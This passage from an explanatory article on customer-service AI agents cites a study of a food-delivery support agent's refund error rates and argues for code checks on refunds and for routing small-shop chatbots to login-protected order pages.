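None of these security tests involved real customers, and published measurements of the six patterns in live customer service are hard to find. The closest may be in *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the support agent at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The agent follows written procedures in seven regions and can issue refunds. Keeta's inspections found failures in 4.60% of conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.97% with a smaller model that Keeta had trained on its own mistakes. Replacing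 GPT-5.4 completely also cut the agent's running cost per order by 70.5%. The study did not measure deliberate attacks, but these rates of ordinary error are enough to justify having code check refunds. Keeta's tests check the resulting business records to see whether a refund happened, regardless of what the model told the customer.

A small shop that rents a chatbot plugin can't redesign how the plugin handles requests. The plugin company would have to build the patterns, but it could do so once for thousands of shops. Until then, a shop can get much of the benefit by leaving the order tools off and having the chatbot link to the order and returns pages already on the shop's website. Those pages require a login and apply the shop's rules without a model, and customers can reach them with one more click.
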